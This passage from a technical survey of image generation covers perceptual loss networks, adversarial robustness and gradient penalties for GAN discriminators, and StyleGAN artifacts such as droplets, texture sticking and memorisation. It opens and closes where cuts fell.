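| Pixel | 66.8 | 0.940 | 0.825 |
| DINOv2 alone | 3,124 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP 2 alone | 3,161 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| LPIPS alone | 158.5 | 0.922 | 0.651 |
| LILIE alone | 55.8 | 0.947 | 0.855 |
| Pixel and DINOv2 | 47.9 | 0.951 | 0.864 |
| Pixel and SigLIP 2 | 52.6 | 0.956 | 0.847 |
| Pixel and LPIPS | 48.7 | 0.950 | 0.858 |
| Pixel and LILIE | 53.0 | 0.947 | 0.857 |

Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 without a pixel loss failed completely, and training on LPIPS without one gave much worse results than a pixel loss alone. Combining any of the three with a pixel loss gave better results than the pixel loss alone. The failed DINOv2 run had the highest precision in the table, so a designer who checked only precision would have chosen it.

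The missing pixel loss may not be the only cause of the failures. In the runs without it, Agarwal and colleagues also removed the noise limit and raised the perceptual loss weight to 1. For DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, they also switched from cosine distance to squared distance. A run that dropped only the pixel loss would show how much each safeguard contributes.

### A loss network that discards nothing

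LILIE was the only learned loss in this comparison that worked without a pixel term. Its invertible encoder $\mathcal E$ turns an image into an array of the same size, from which the image can be recovered exactly. The loss is the squared distance between $\mathcal E(\hat x)$ and $\mathcal E(x)$, so it is zero only for identical images, as with DISTS.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the encoder together with a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, to make correct captions. They added noise to the encoder's output, and the vision-language model wrote a caption from the result. Information needed for the caption has to survive the noise, so the encoder learns to devote more of its output to that information. The researchers rescaled the output to a fixed overall size before adding noise, because otherwise the encoder could have made the noise irrelevant by enlarging all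 its output values.

LILIE helped only when its encoder had been trained with noise. In a shorter test with a smaller generator, the pixel loss alone gave a Fréchet distance of 114.9. Adding LILIE lowered it to 92.1 when the encoder had been trained with a moderate amount of noise. With an encoder trained without noise, LILIE gave 1,502 on its own and more than 1,800 when combined with the pixel loss. That encoder was just as invertible as the others, so guaranteeing that only identical images have zero distance was again not enough to make a good loss, even with the pixel loss added.

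The cause may resemble the hidden codes in CycleGAN. If nothing disturbs the encoder's output, the vision-language model can recover the caption from very faint variations, and training doesn't push the encoder to give visible content larger differences than invisible detail. The distance between two outputs then barely reflects how different the images look. Noise prevents this by making faint variations unreadable. The loss also depends on meaningful captions. When the researchers trained the encoder on captions made of random words, the distance was 82.1, slightly worse than the 80.2 from pixels alone, while real captions reduced it to 65.9.

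LILIE's advantage is that it works on its own. It doesn't give the best images, since LPIPS and DINOv2 both had lower Fréchet distances when combined with a pixel loss. After twice as much training, all four combinations had distances between 38 and 41, compared with 49 for the pixel loss alone. LILIE's encoder also needs captioned images and took about 40 hours to train on 32 Google TPUs.

The gains were much smaller on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects in a prompt appear in the picture. The generator trained on pixels scored 33.6%, the one trained on LILIE alone 32.5%, and the one trained on both 36.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. LILIE alone had reduced the Fréchet distance by 11 points, but it did not measurably improve how well the generator followed the prompt.

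## Making GAN discriminators hard to fool

The perceptual losses described so far stay fixed while a generator trains on them, but a GAN's discriminator keeps learning. Let $G$ now stand for the generator, which turns random numbers $z$ into images. The discriminator $D$ gives each image $x$ a score, high for images it classes as generated and low for images it classes as real. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

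$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathcal L(G,D)=\mathbb E_x[f(-D(x))]+\mathbb E_z[f(D(G(z)))]$$

The function $f$ determines the type of GAN. The original GAN uses $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$, which makes the score the log-odds that an image is generated. The least-squares GAN (LSGAN) uses $f(t)=-\tfrac12(1-t)^2$, so $D$ learns to output 1 for generated images and −1 for real ones. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) uses $f(t)=t$ and requires $D$ to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

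In theory, the generator's loss is $\ell(G)=\max_D\mathcal L(G,D)$, the value reached by the best possible discriminator for the generator's current outputs. A pattern that fools the current discriminator lowers this loss only if it would also fool a retrained one. But training never computes the maximum, because the discriminator takes only one or a few steps for each generator step.

*Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) tests its theory on the Dirac-GAN, a toy model that shows how GAN training can fail to converge. Every real "image" is the number 0, every generated one is the number $\theta$, and the discriminator is $D(x)=\psi x$. With the WGAN loss and no limit on $\psi$, the objective is $\psi\theta$. The discriminator raises $\psi$ at a rate of $\theta$, and the generator lowers $\theta$ at a rate of $\psi$. If both start at 1, $\theta$ falls to 0, where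 it should stop. But $\psi$ is still positive, so negative numbers score as more real than the real data, and $\theta$ keeps falling. The discriminator then lowers $\psi$ until it is negative, and $\theta$ rises again. Since $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, $\theta$ and $\psi$ circle the solution forever. If both are updated at the same time in finite steps, they spiral outwards.

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) expect the same of full-sized GANs, because the generator can easily replace any adversarial pattern the discriminator has learned to recognise.

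### Whether generators find adversarial examples

In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) looked for such patterns in generated images, which Liu and Hsieh did not do. They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. They took images that the discriminator correctly classed as generated and searched within a distance of 0.1 for another output of the same generator that it classed as real. In several types of GAN, a large and unstable share of the images had such a neighbour.

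Generators can therefore produce adversarial examples without an attacker adding a perturbation. It is less clear whether training steers them towards these examples. Any image close to a discriminator's boundary between the two classes has neighbours on the other side, so some of these examples may come from discriminators that were just uncertain.

The researchers also attacked a discriminator trained on handwritten digits. Projected gradient descent needed an average of 3.2 steps to make it classify a generated digit as real, and 3.88 steps to make it classify a real digit as generated. With their training method, Direct Adversarial Training, those averages rose to 37.36 and 7.44 steps.

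Before each discriminator update, this method changes every image by one gradient step to bring its score closer to the average score of the opposite class, then trains the discriminator on the changed images. When the step is small, this works like a penalty on the discriminator's gradient wherever the discriminator is right. Where the discriminator is wrong, the method rewards a steeper gradient, which should help the discriminator correct the mistake.

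FID fell in all 15 combinations of three GANs and five datasets. The largest percentage drop was for pictures of bedrooms, from 23.54 to 20.43, and the smallest was on CIFAR-10, from 17.71 to 17.69. With one GAN on CIFAR-10, FID fell from 19.75 to 17.93 when the researchers attacked both real and generated images, but only to 19.48 with real images alone and 19.64 with generated ones alone. Attacking images during the generator's updates ruined training and gave an FID of about 300.

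Liu and Hsieh's evidence concerns speed. Let $K_D$ be the discriminator's Lipschitz constant and $K_G$ the generator's, measured with respect to its weights $w$. Changing an image's score by 1, roughly enough to turn a verdict of generated into one of real, requires

$$1\le K_DK_G\,\|w_{t+1}-w_t\| .$$

A steep discriminator has a large $K_D$, so the generator may be able to fool it with a very small change to its weights. Liu and Hsieh conclude that steep discriminators slow training down. But the inequality only gives a minimum size for the change, so it does not prove that a small change will be enough.

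Rob-GAN attacks the real images before its discriminator trains on them. In tests on 143 classes of ImageNet photographs, training converged three to seven times faster, and the results beat those of SN-GAN, a leading system at the time, on the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the classes vary. Rob-GAN's generator also learns to make images that its own discriminator can classify, which may raise the score without making the images more realistic. Comparing Rob-GAN with and without attacks is more informative because both versions train the generator this way, and the attacks still sped up training.

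### Why a robust discriminator gives a smooth loss

Zhou and Krähenbühl proved that the generator's loss changes smoothly if small changes to its outputs barely affect the discriminator. Their condition is

$$\mathbb E_z\big|D(G(z))-D(G(z)+u(z))\big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }u\text{ with }\|u(z)\|<\delta .$$

Here $u$ can add a different faint pattern to every image. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for all possible inputs, while this condition covers only inputs near the images the generator produces. The condition also allows the score to change sharply for a few images as long as the average change stays small.

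To prove the result, take the best discriminator for $G$, call it $D_G$, and compare $G$ with a generator that adds $u$ to every output. $D_G$ may not be the best discriminator for the altered generator, so $\ell(G+u)$ is at least $\mathcal L(G+u,D_G)$. Therefore

$$\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)\le\mathbb E_z\big[f(D_G(G(z)))-f(D_G(G(z)+u(z)))\big].$$

The terms for real images have cancelled out, because both generators face the same real images. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $C$, the right side is below $C\varepsilon$. Swapping the two generators gives the same limit in the other direction, so

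$$|\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)|<C\varepsilon .$$

For the original GAN and WGAN, $C$ is 1. Zhou and Krähenbühl define $C$ as the average slope of $f$, which is not quite enough because the steepest parts of $f$ may coincide with the largest changes in $D$. Using the largest slope avoids this problem, but LSGAN's slope has no upper limit, so the result is weaker for LSGAN.

A generator can gain $\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)$ by adding a faint pattern $u$ to its images. The theorem limits this gain even when the discriminator is optimal. It also implies that any GAN loss changes gradually with the generator's weights if $G$ and $D$ both have finite Lipschitz constants. *Wasserstein GAN* had argued that only the WGAN loss had this property. According to Zhou and Krähenbühl, that paper's counterexample against other losses needs a discriminator with infinitely large weights.

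In the Dirac-GAN, suppose the discriminator's output may change by at most 0.1 when its input shifts by up to 0.05. Then $0.05\,|\psi|\le0.1$, so the slope $\psi$ cannot exceed 2 in magnitude, and the WGAN loss becomes $\ell(\theta)=2|\theta|$. Moving $\theta$ by 0.05 changes this loss by at most 0.1, as the theorem predicts. With no limit on $\psi$, the best discriminator makes the WGAN loss infinite for every $\theta$ except 0. The original GAN's loss without a limit is −0.69 whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.001 and drops to −1.39 only at exactly 0, so the generator has no gradient to follow.

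The limit doesn't completely prevent circling. The loss $2|\theta|$ has a slope of 2 right up to the solution, so a generator taking steps of fixed size overshoots. In Zhou and Krähenbühl's simulations, the limited Dirac-GAN came within some distance of the solution, and a stricter limit brought it closer.

### From a strict limit to a penalty

Enforcing a strict limit in a deep network is difficult, so Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract a penalty from the discriminator's objective. They call it adversarial regularisation:

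$$\max_D\ \mathcal L(G,D)-\lambda\rho,\qquad \rho=\mathbb E_z\max_{\|v\|<\delta}\big(D(G(z))-D(G(z)+v)\big)^2$$

The size of $\lambda$ determines how robust the best discriminator has to be. A discriminator that outputs 0 for every image has no penalty and reaches an objective of $2f(0)$, so the best one must reach at least that. If $f$ is never positive, $\mathcal L$ is never positive either, and it follows that $\lambda\rho\le-2f(0)$. An average change is never larger than the square root of the average squared change, so

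$$\mathbb E_z\big|D(G(z))-D(G(z)+u(z))\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{-2f(0)}{\lambda}} .$$

For the original GAN, $f(0)=-\log 2$, and the limit is about 1.18 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.12 at $\lambda=100$. A change of 1.18 can raise the estimated probability that an image is generated from 50% to 76%, which is a lot for an invisible pattern. A change of 0.12 can raise it only to 53%. Because of the square root, making the limit ten times smaller requires a $\lambda$ a hundred times larger. The guarantee holds only for the best discriminator, which training may never reach.

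WGAN falls outside this proof, since $f(t)=t$ can be positive. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty is $\lambda\delta^2\psi^2$, and the best slope is $\theta/(2\lambda\delta^2)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from 0. But the penalty lets the generator settle at the solution, because the loss becomes $\theta^2/(4\lambda\delta^2)$, a parabola that flattens out at 0. The penalised version converged in the simulations.

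Zhou and Krähenbühl found $v$ by taking a single step along the discriminator's gradient. For a small $\delta$, the penalty is then roughly $\delta^2\|\nabla D\|^2$, so adversarial regularisation approximately penalises the squared gradient norm at generated images.

They found this penalty was often too weak in practice, and added a second method called robust feature matching. It compares activations in the discriminator's second-to-last layer instead of its output, and also penalises $\alpha$ times the squared length of the last layer's weights. The corresponding limit is $-f(0)/(\lambda\sqrt\alpha)$. With their $\alpha$ of 0.0001, this is about 69 at $\lambda=1$, far looser than 1.18, so the guarantee can't explain why feature matching would work better.

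### The FID results and a rerun

Zhou and Krähenbühl compared both methods against no regularisation, instance noise (random noise added to the discriminator's inputs) and WGAN's usual gradient penalty. Li, Xia and colleagues later reran most of the comparison with the released code but different training settings. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10.

| Regularisation | Original GAN | Original GAN, rerun | LSGAN | LSGAN, rerun | WGAN | WGAN, rerun |
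|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.25 | 30.20 | 32.03 | 25.20 | 41.58 | 29.43 |
| Instance noise | 32.28 | – | 32.89 | – | 49.80 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 30.22 | 27.80 | 29.72 | 24.40 | 26.20 | 26.03 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 24.06 | 29.37 | 27.42 | 26.49 | 28.42 | 27.26 |
| Robust feature matching | 24.50 | 27.89 | 25.22 | 26.05 | 24.90 | 26.83 |

In the first study, adversarial regularisation lowered the original GAN's FID by 10 points, and the gradient penalty lowered it by 4. The gradient penalty beat adversarial regularisation only with WGAN, the loss it was designed for. In the rerun, the gradient penalty beat both proposed methods with every loss, though by just 0.09 in one case. With LSGAN, both proposed methods were worse than no regularisation. The rerun comes from researchers with a competing method, so they also had an interest in the outcome. Their method had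 the lowest FID in their table, beating the gradient penalty by 0.02 to 0.82.

The ranking evidently depends on the training settings. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Krähenbühl tried 55 random combinations of loss, architecture, batch size and learning rate. Robust feature matching gave the lowest FID in 37 combinations, the gradient penalty in 11, instance noise in 6 and no regularisation in 1. No regularisation was the worst choice in 39. These results show much more clearly that some regularisation helps than which kind is best.

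Stronger attacks did not produce better generators. With the original GAN loss, replacing the single gradient step with projected gradient descent worsened FID from 24.06 to 26.00 for adversarial regularisation and from 24.50 to 27.43 for feature matching. A discriminator can probably use too much of its capacity resisting attacks that the generator would never produce.

### Where each method limits the discriminator

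The main methods differ in which inputs they cover and in whether they limit the worst possible change or only a typical one.

| Method | What it limits | Where | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Size of each weight | All inputs | Very loose, or so tight that signals fade |
| Spectral normalisation | Lipschitz constant of each layer | All inputs | Limits useful responses too |
| WGAN gradient penalty | Gradient's departure from length 1 | Between real and generated images | Gradient of a gradient; slope remains at the solution |
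| R1 and R2 penalties | Squared length of the gradient | Real images (R1), generated images (R2) | Gradient of a gradient |
| Instance noise | Response to random changes | Around real and generated images | Hides fine detail from the discriminator |
| Adversarial training | Response to the worst change an attack finds | Around the attacked images | Extra gradient steps; no cover against other attacks |

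WGAN originally limited the discriminator's Lipschitz constant by clipping its weights. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and its weights are clipped to between -0.01 and 0.01. If all the weights are at the limit with the same sign, the layer can magnify a change in its input tenfold, and ten such layers can magnify it ten billion times. If the signs are random instead, each layer multiplies a change by at most about 0.63, so ten layers shrink it to at most about 1% of its original size.

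Spectral normalisation directly limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, so the layer's constant becomes 1. ReLU and other common activation functions have a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Liu and Hsieh object that limiting the constant over all inputs restricts the discriminator more than necessary, since only inputs near real images matter.

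Gradient penalties act on a sample of inputs. WGAN's version, often called WGAN-GP, picks a random point $\hat x$ on the line between a real and a generated image and adds the penalty $(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|-1)^2$. It therefore makes the discriminator steeper wherever its slope is below 1. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, explain why this prevents convergence. Once the generated images match the real ones, $D$ should be flat so that it stops pushing the generator, but the penalty keeps it sloped, as in the Dirac-GAN with a strict limit. R1 and R2 instead pull the gradient towards zero:

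$$R_1=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E_x\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E_z\|\nabla D(G(z))\|^2$$

Instance noise turns out to be related to these penalties. Add Gaussian noise $n$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to a generated image, and expand the discriminator's objective to second order:

$$\mathbb E_n f(D(x+n))\approx f(D(x))+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big[f''(D(x))\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2+f'(D(x))\,\nabla^2D(x)\big]$$

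For the original GAN, $f''$ is negative, so the noise penalises the squared gradient. The noise also adds the last term, which measures the discriminator's curvature, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the curvature terms for real and generated images cancel as the discriminator approaches its optimum. For WGAN, $f''$ is zero, so noise doesn't penalise the gradient. This could explain why noise worsened WGAN's FID on CIFAR-10. But on CelebA, a set of face photographs, noise improved WGAN's FID from 53.50 to 19.41, so the lack of a gradient penalty can't fully explain how noise affects WGAN.

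Two other papers use "robust" in different senses. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020) also look for the worst random numbers $z$ to give the generator, and train it to make a good image from those. They report improvements in five GANs. In *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018) study generators that can still learn when someone occasionally falsifies the discriminator's feedback.

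### How a limited slope changes the gradient

Smoothness changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The change in size alone would matter little, because optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps. Suppose the average real and generated images differ by 5 units in overall composition and by 0.1 units in a faint pixel pattern. If a linear discriminator gives these differences weights $a$ and $b$, the gap between its average scores is $5a+0.1b$.

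Without a limit on its weights, the discriminator can separate the two groups by the faint pattern alone, as long as the pattern is consistent and $b$ is large enough. The generator's gradient then mostly changes something no viewer would notice. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 means $a^2+b^2$ cannot exceed 1, and the gap between the two groups' scores is largest when each weight is proportional to the groups' difference in that feature. That gives $a\approx0.9998$ and $b\approx0.02$, so composition has fifty times the weight of the pattern. Adding a squared-gradient penalty to the WGAN loss gives the same ratio.

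A smooth discriminator, like any smooth loss network, responds weakly to fine detail, so a faint checkerboard pattern may survive at least until the larger differences have gone. Instance noise has a similar drawback. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia et al., 2025) gave its discriminator clean images because adding noise would have led to artifacts in the generated ones.

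### R3GAN and the need for both penalties

Huang and colleagues' system, R3GAN, is a recent attempt to build a good GAN on a well-behaved loss without the usual collection of tricks. It uses both R1 and R2. It also uses a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image against a real one:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb E_{x,z}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big]$$

The idea comes from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which applies it to almost any GAN. Huang and colleagues wanted it because it helps prevent mode dropping, where a generator leaves out part of the variety in the real data. With an ordinary loss, the discriminator can separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator then only has to move its images just past that boundary, and they may all cross at the same place. Comparing each generated image with a real one keeps a boundary near every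 real image.

Huang and colleagues tested the combination on images made of three stacked digits, which form 1,000 equally common types. They used a separate classifier to count how many of these types each generator produced.

| Loss and penalties | Types produced |
|---|---|
| Relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary loss, R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic loss, R1 only | Training diverged |
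| Ordinary loss, R1 only | Training diverged |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient at generated images exploded, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. R1 alone is enough to prove that training converges once both networks are close to the solution, but early in training they are far from it, and a discriminator that is flat at real images can be arbitrarily steep elsewhere. Liu and Hsieh saw a similar pattern in an adversarially trained classifier, whose slope stayed low around its training images but kept growing around test images. The result also fits Li, Xia and colleagues' finding that attacking only one kind of image hardly helped.

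R1 alone is sometimes enough for stable training, as Huang and colleagues found when they removed the tricks from the face generator StyleGAN2. Switching this simplified version to the new loss lowered its FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the generator and discriminator then lowered it to 7.05. The loss improved image quality mainly by making training stable enough for better architectures. After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

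The recipe is also used beyond images. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), a paper on models that predict future states, trains a baseline GAN with the relativistic loss and both penalties. The penalty weight falls steadily from 0.05 to 0.005 during training, so the discriminator can become steeper as the generator improves.

### Penalties for very large discriminators

One-step generators made from diffusion models are far bigger than R3GAN. Lin and colleagues trained a generator and a discriminator of 8 billion parameters each, starting both from a pretrained diffusion model. Computing R1 exactly was impractical because training on it requires differentiating the discriminator's gradient. Several standard tools for large models did not support that, including FlashAttention and the software that splits a model across many processors.

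They used an approximation that needs only the discriminator's output for a real image and for a slightly noisy copy:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x,n}\big(D(x)-D(x+n)\big)^2\approx\lambda\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_x\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

The approximation holds because a small change $n$ shifts the score by about $\nabla D\cdot n$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla D\|^2$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100 and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.01 for images and 0.1 for video, so the squared gradient has a weight of about 1 for images and 10 for video. Without this term, the discriminator's loss soon fell to almost zero and the generator produced flat coloured plates.

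This penalty differs from adversarial regularisation only in where it applies and in the direction of the change. Zhou and Krähenbühl's single step follows the gradient, while Lin and colleagues' noise is random. For changes of the same length, a random direction in an input with $N$ values produces on average only $1/N$ of the squared response that the gradient direction produces. The random version compensates with a much longer change, which makes the approximation less exact. A step along the gradient would work with the same software, since training can treat the step as fixed and needs no second derivative, but it would require an additional backward pass.

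Like R1, the penalty covers only real images, which was not enough in R3GAN's digit test. It may have been enough here because both networks started from a trained diffusion model, so the generated images were never very far from real ones. Training was also short. The image model adapted quickly, and the researchers kept the version after 350 generator updates because quality then began to decline.

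*SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged or low-resolution video in one step, builds on this method, including its approximated R1. Adversarial training has since become common for fast video generation. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a version that produces video frame by frame for live streaming. It also describes two other methods, Adversarial Self-Distillation and Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium, which train generators to work in one or a few steps.

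### What a smooth discriminator still lets through

A discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still respond to invisible patterns. In the earlier linear example, changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by one brightness level gave a change with a length of about 1.5, so the discriminator's score can shift by up to about 1.5. If the estimated probability that the image is generated was 50%, that shift is enough to lower it to 18%. The length grows with the number of values, so at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels the score can shift by up to about 7.

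The guarantees also do not cover large changes. A generator can change its images greatly over many small steps, and each step may lower the loss by the permitted amount whether or not the images improve. A smooth discriminator may still miss some kinds of fault.

Missing variety is a clear example, because every image can be fine on its own. In the digit test, using both penalties kept training stable, but the generator produced all the types only with the relativistic loss.

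Lin and colleagues had raters compare their one-step images with those from the original diffusion model, which takes 25 steps. On visual fidelity, such as detail and realistic colour, the share who preferred the one-step images was 37 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the originals. The one-step images lost by 13 points on the structure of objects and bodies, and by 8 on matching the prompt. One-step videos won by 10 points on fidelity and lost by 39 on structure. Lin and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to do in one step what the diffusion model does in 25. The discriminator's design also contributed, since structure improved when the discriminator used features from several of its layers instead of only the last.

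## Other shortcuts in GAN training

A smooth discriminator limits what a generator can gain from faint patterns, but GAN training also has shortcuts that produce large, visible faults. Some arise when the generator works around a restriction in its own layers. Others arise because the discriminator can separate real from generated images by a cue that has little to do with realism.

### Droplets in StyleGAN images

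Most images from StyleGAN, a face generator, contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. The blob first appeared inside the generator at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and was in every feature map (the grid of values in one channel) from there on, even when it was hard to spot in the finished image. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blob to the generator's normalisation and removed it in their next system, StyleGAN2.

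StyleGAN uses adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which gives each feature map a new mean and variance. Because it rescales each map separately, it can erase information about their relative strengths. Karras and colleagues think the generator used the droplet-shaped artifacts in StyleGAN's images to get this information past the normalisation. In a 64 by 64 map whose 4,096 values have a standard deviation of 1, changing a single value to 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so normalisation leaves the rest of the map about a tenth as strong as it would otherwise be. The generator can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map by varying the height of this spike.

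The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation, which supports this explanation. They also found that about one image in a thousand had no droplet, and those images were severely corrupted. This may be why the droplet persisted through training even though a discriminator should easily detect such a regular blob. Shrinking the spike alone would change the scale of the whole map, so small steps away from the spike probably raised the generator's loss.

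StyleGAN2 rescales the weights of each convolution instead of its output:

$$w''_{ijk}=\frac{s_i\,w_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(s_i\,w_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the filter, $s_i$ is the scale the chosen style gives to map $i$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The square root is the standard deviation the output would have if the inputs were independent with a standard deviation of 1. It doesn't depend on the actual activations, so a spike no longer affects the scale.

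The change removed the droplets but lowered FID only from 4.40 to 4.39. FID was therefore almost insensitive to a fault that affected most of the images.

AdaIN may not be the whole cause of the droplet artifacts. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes them to StyleGAN's architecture, which allows some activations to grow much larger than others, and reports no such artifacts in style transfer with AdaIN. However, *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) describes droplets in an image translator that uses AdaIN. The paper's fix keeps AdaIN but restricts the scale and shift to values between 0 and 1.

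### Texture that sticks to the screen

The original StyleGAN had another fault. When a generated head turned, the teeth stayed aligned with the camera. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, a method that trains the generator at low resolution first and adds layers for finer detail later. StyleGAN2 dropped the method, but fine detail such as hair and fur still tended to stay at the same pixel coordinates while the face moved. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) called this texture sticking in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* and designed StyleGAN3 to prevent it.

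The discriminator scores single images, so it rewards convincing hair whether or not the hair would move with the head. A generator can therefore score well with textures fixed to the pixel grid, provided that its layers have information about position on the grid. They are not supposed to have this information, but it leaks in through the image borders, the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel, and aliasing, which is false detail caused by sampling a signal too coarsely.

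A layer can enlarge a 4 by 4 map to 8 by 8 by copying each value into a 2 by 2 block. The blocks reveal whether a pixel's row and column are odd or even. Each further enlargement reveals another binary digit of the position, until the network can work out the full coordinates. Smoother enlargement makes these clues fainter but doesn't remove them, and the generator learns to amplify what remains. CycleGAN's second translator amplified hidden codes similarly. Activation functions such as ReLU also cause aliasing, because the sharp corners they introduce contain frequencies too high for the grid.

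The researchers measured sticking by shifting the generator's input and comparing the result with a shifted copy of the original output. They report the error in decibels, where higher values mean smaller errors. The table shows their results on photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels as they added changes one at a time.

| Generator | FID | Translation score (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – |
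| Input replaced by a pattern of waves | 4.79 | 16.23 |
| Noise inputs removed | 4.54 | 15.81 |
| Generator simplified | 5.21 | 19.47 |
| Margins and better enlargement filters added | 6.02 | 24.62 |
| Filters added around activation functions | 6.35 | 30.60 |
| Stronger filtering in most layers | 4.78 | 43.90 |
| Input able to shift and rotate | 4.64 | 45.20 |
| Filters adjusted for each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 |

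A score of 16.23 means a typical error of about 39 brightness levels out of 255, while 63.01 means an error of about 0.2 of a level. Removing the noise inputs made no difference at first, but putting them back into the finished generator lowered its score from 63.01 to 24.46. A single leak is evidently enough to bring back much of the sticking, so a necessary fix can look useless when the fixes are tested one at a time.

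FID was again a poor guide, because it compares sets of still images and sticking is a fault in how images change. FID got worse during three of the steps that reduced sticking, and on a standard set of aligned faces at full resolution, StyleGAN3-T scored slightly worse than StyleGAN2 (2.79 against 2.70).

In StyleGAN3, teeth still don't move correctly as the head turns. The researchers changed only the generator, and they suspect that the discriminator favours front teeth at particular pixel positions.

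### Traces of resizing and compression

Some of the discriminator's cues come from how the training images were prepared. Karras and colleagues give the example of cartoons shrunk without proper filtering, which leaves jagged edges aligned with the pixel grid. Black bars around an image and low-quality JPEGs can cause the same problem. JPEG compresses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression leaves visible edges at every eighth pixel. A generator built to ignore the grid has difficulty reproducing such traces, so the discriminator could use them to recognise real images. A generator with access to the grid could learn to draw the JPEG edges, which would remove that cue, but designers seldom want those edges in the output.

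The obvious remedy is to prepare the data carefully. The StyleGAN3 team made a properly resized version of AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, but did not measure how much discriminators rely on these traces. They suggest that the generator may still need information about the pixel grid for retro pixel graphics, where jagged edges are part of the style.

The discriminator can also exploit a delay in the generator's learning. In one version of StyleGAN3, the generator sometimes began to produce fine detail slightly late, so the discriminator could trivially tell its images from real ones, and training collapsed. The researchers prevented this by blurring every image the discriminator received, starting with a blur of 10 pixels and reducing it to zero over the first 200,000 images.

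### Memorising the training set

If the training set is small, a discriminator can learn which images are in it. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of different sizes from a collection of 70,000 faces. FID fell similarly at the start of every run but later began to rise, and it did so sooner with fewer images. By then, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images had diverged. It increasingly gave real photographs held back from training the same scores as generated ones, so it was no longer recognising real photographs in general.

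A discriminator can memorise training images without ruining the generator. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a forum post, quotes a test from the paper on BigGAN, a large image generator. Before training collapsed, BigGAN's discriminators classified over 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of real images from a validation set. The BigGAN researchers thought this was compatible with the discriminator's job of giving the generator a useful signal. The post points out that a discriminator that accepted only memorised images should have scored close to 0% on the validation set. One suggestion in the discussion is that the discriminator's scores are more or less arbitrary for images that are neither generated nor from the training set.

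The generator needs the gradient at its own images to keep providing useful information. In Karras and colleagues' runs with little data, this gradient became very simple over time. The discriminator relied on a handful of features, and the generator could produce nonsensical images as long as it got those features right.

### When augmentation leaks

The usual remedy for memorisation is augmentation, which means training on randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the images. This works for a classifier because a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. If a GAN's designer augments only the real images, though, the augmentation leaks into the output, and the generator learns to produce rotated cats.

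An earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, trained the discriminator to give an image and its augmented copy the same score. But a discriminator that ignores shifts cannot penalise a generator for shifting its images. When Karras and colleagues tested the method with small shifts, the generated faces were no longer properly centred.

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* proposes augmenting every image that reaches the discriminator, real or generated, including during the generator's updates. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* proposes the same approach. The generator then has to produce images that match the real ones after both have been distorted. Whether the undistorted images also have to match depends on whether the original distribution of images can, in principle, be worked out from the distorted one. Individual images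 need not be recoverable. For example, an augmentation that blacks out 90% of images at random is safe because the remaining 10% still show what the originals look like.

Rotation shows how the condition can fail. Suppose all real photographs are upright, and with probability $p$ the augmentation turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally likely. If a share $q_k$ of the generated images has orientation $k$ before augmentation, the share afterwards is

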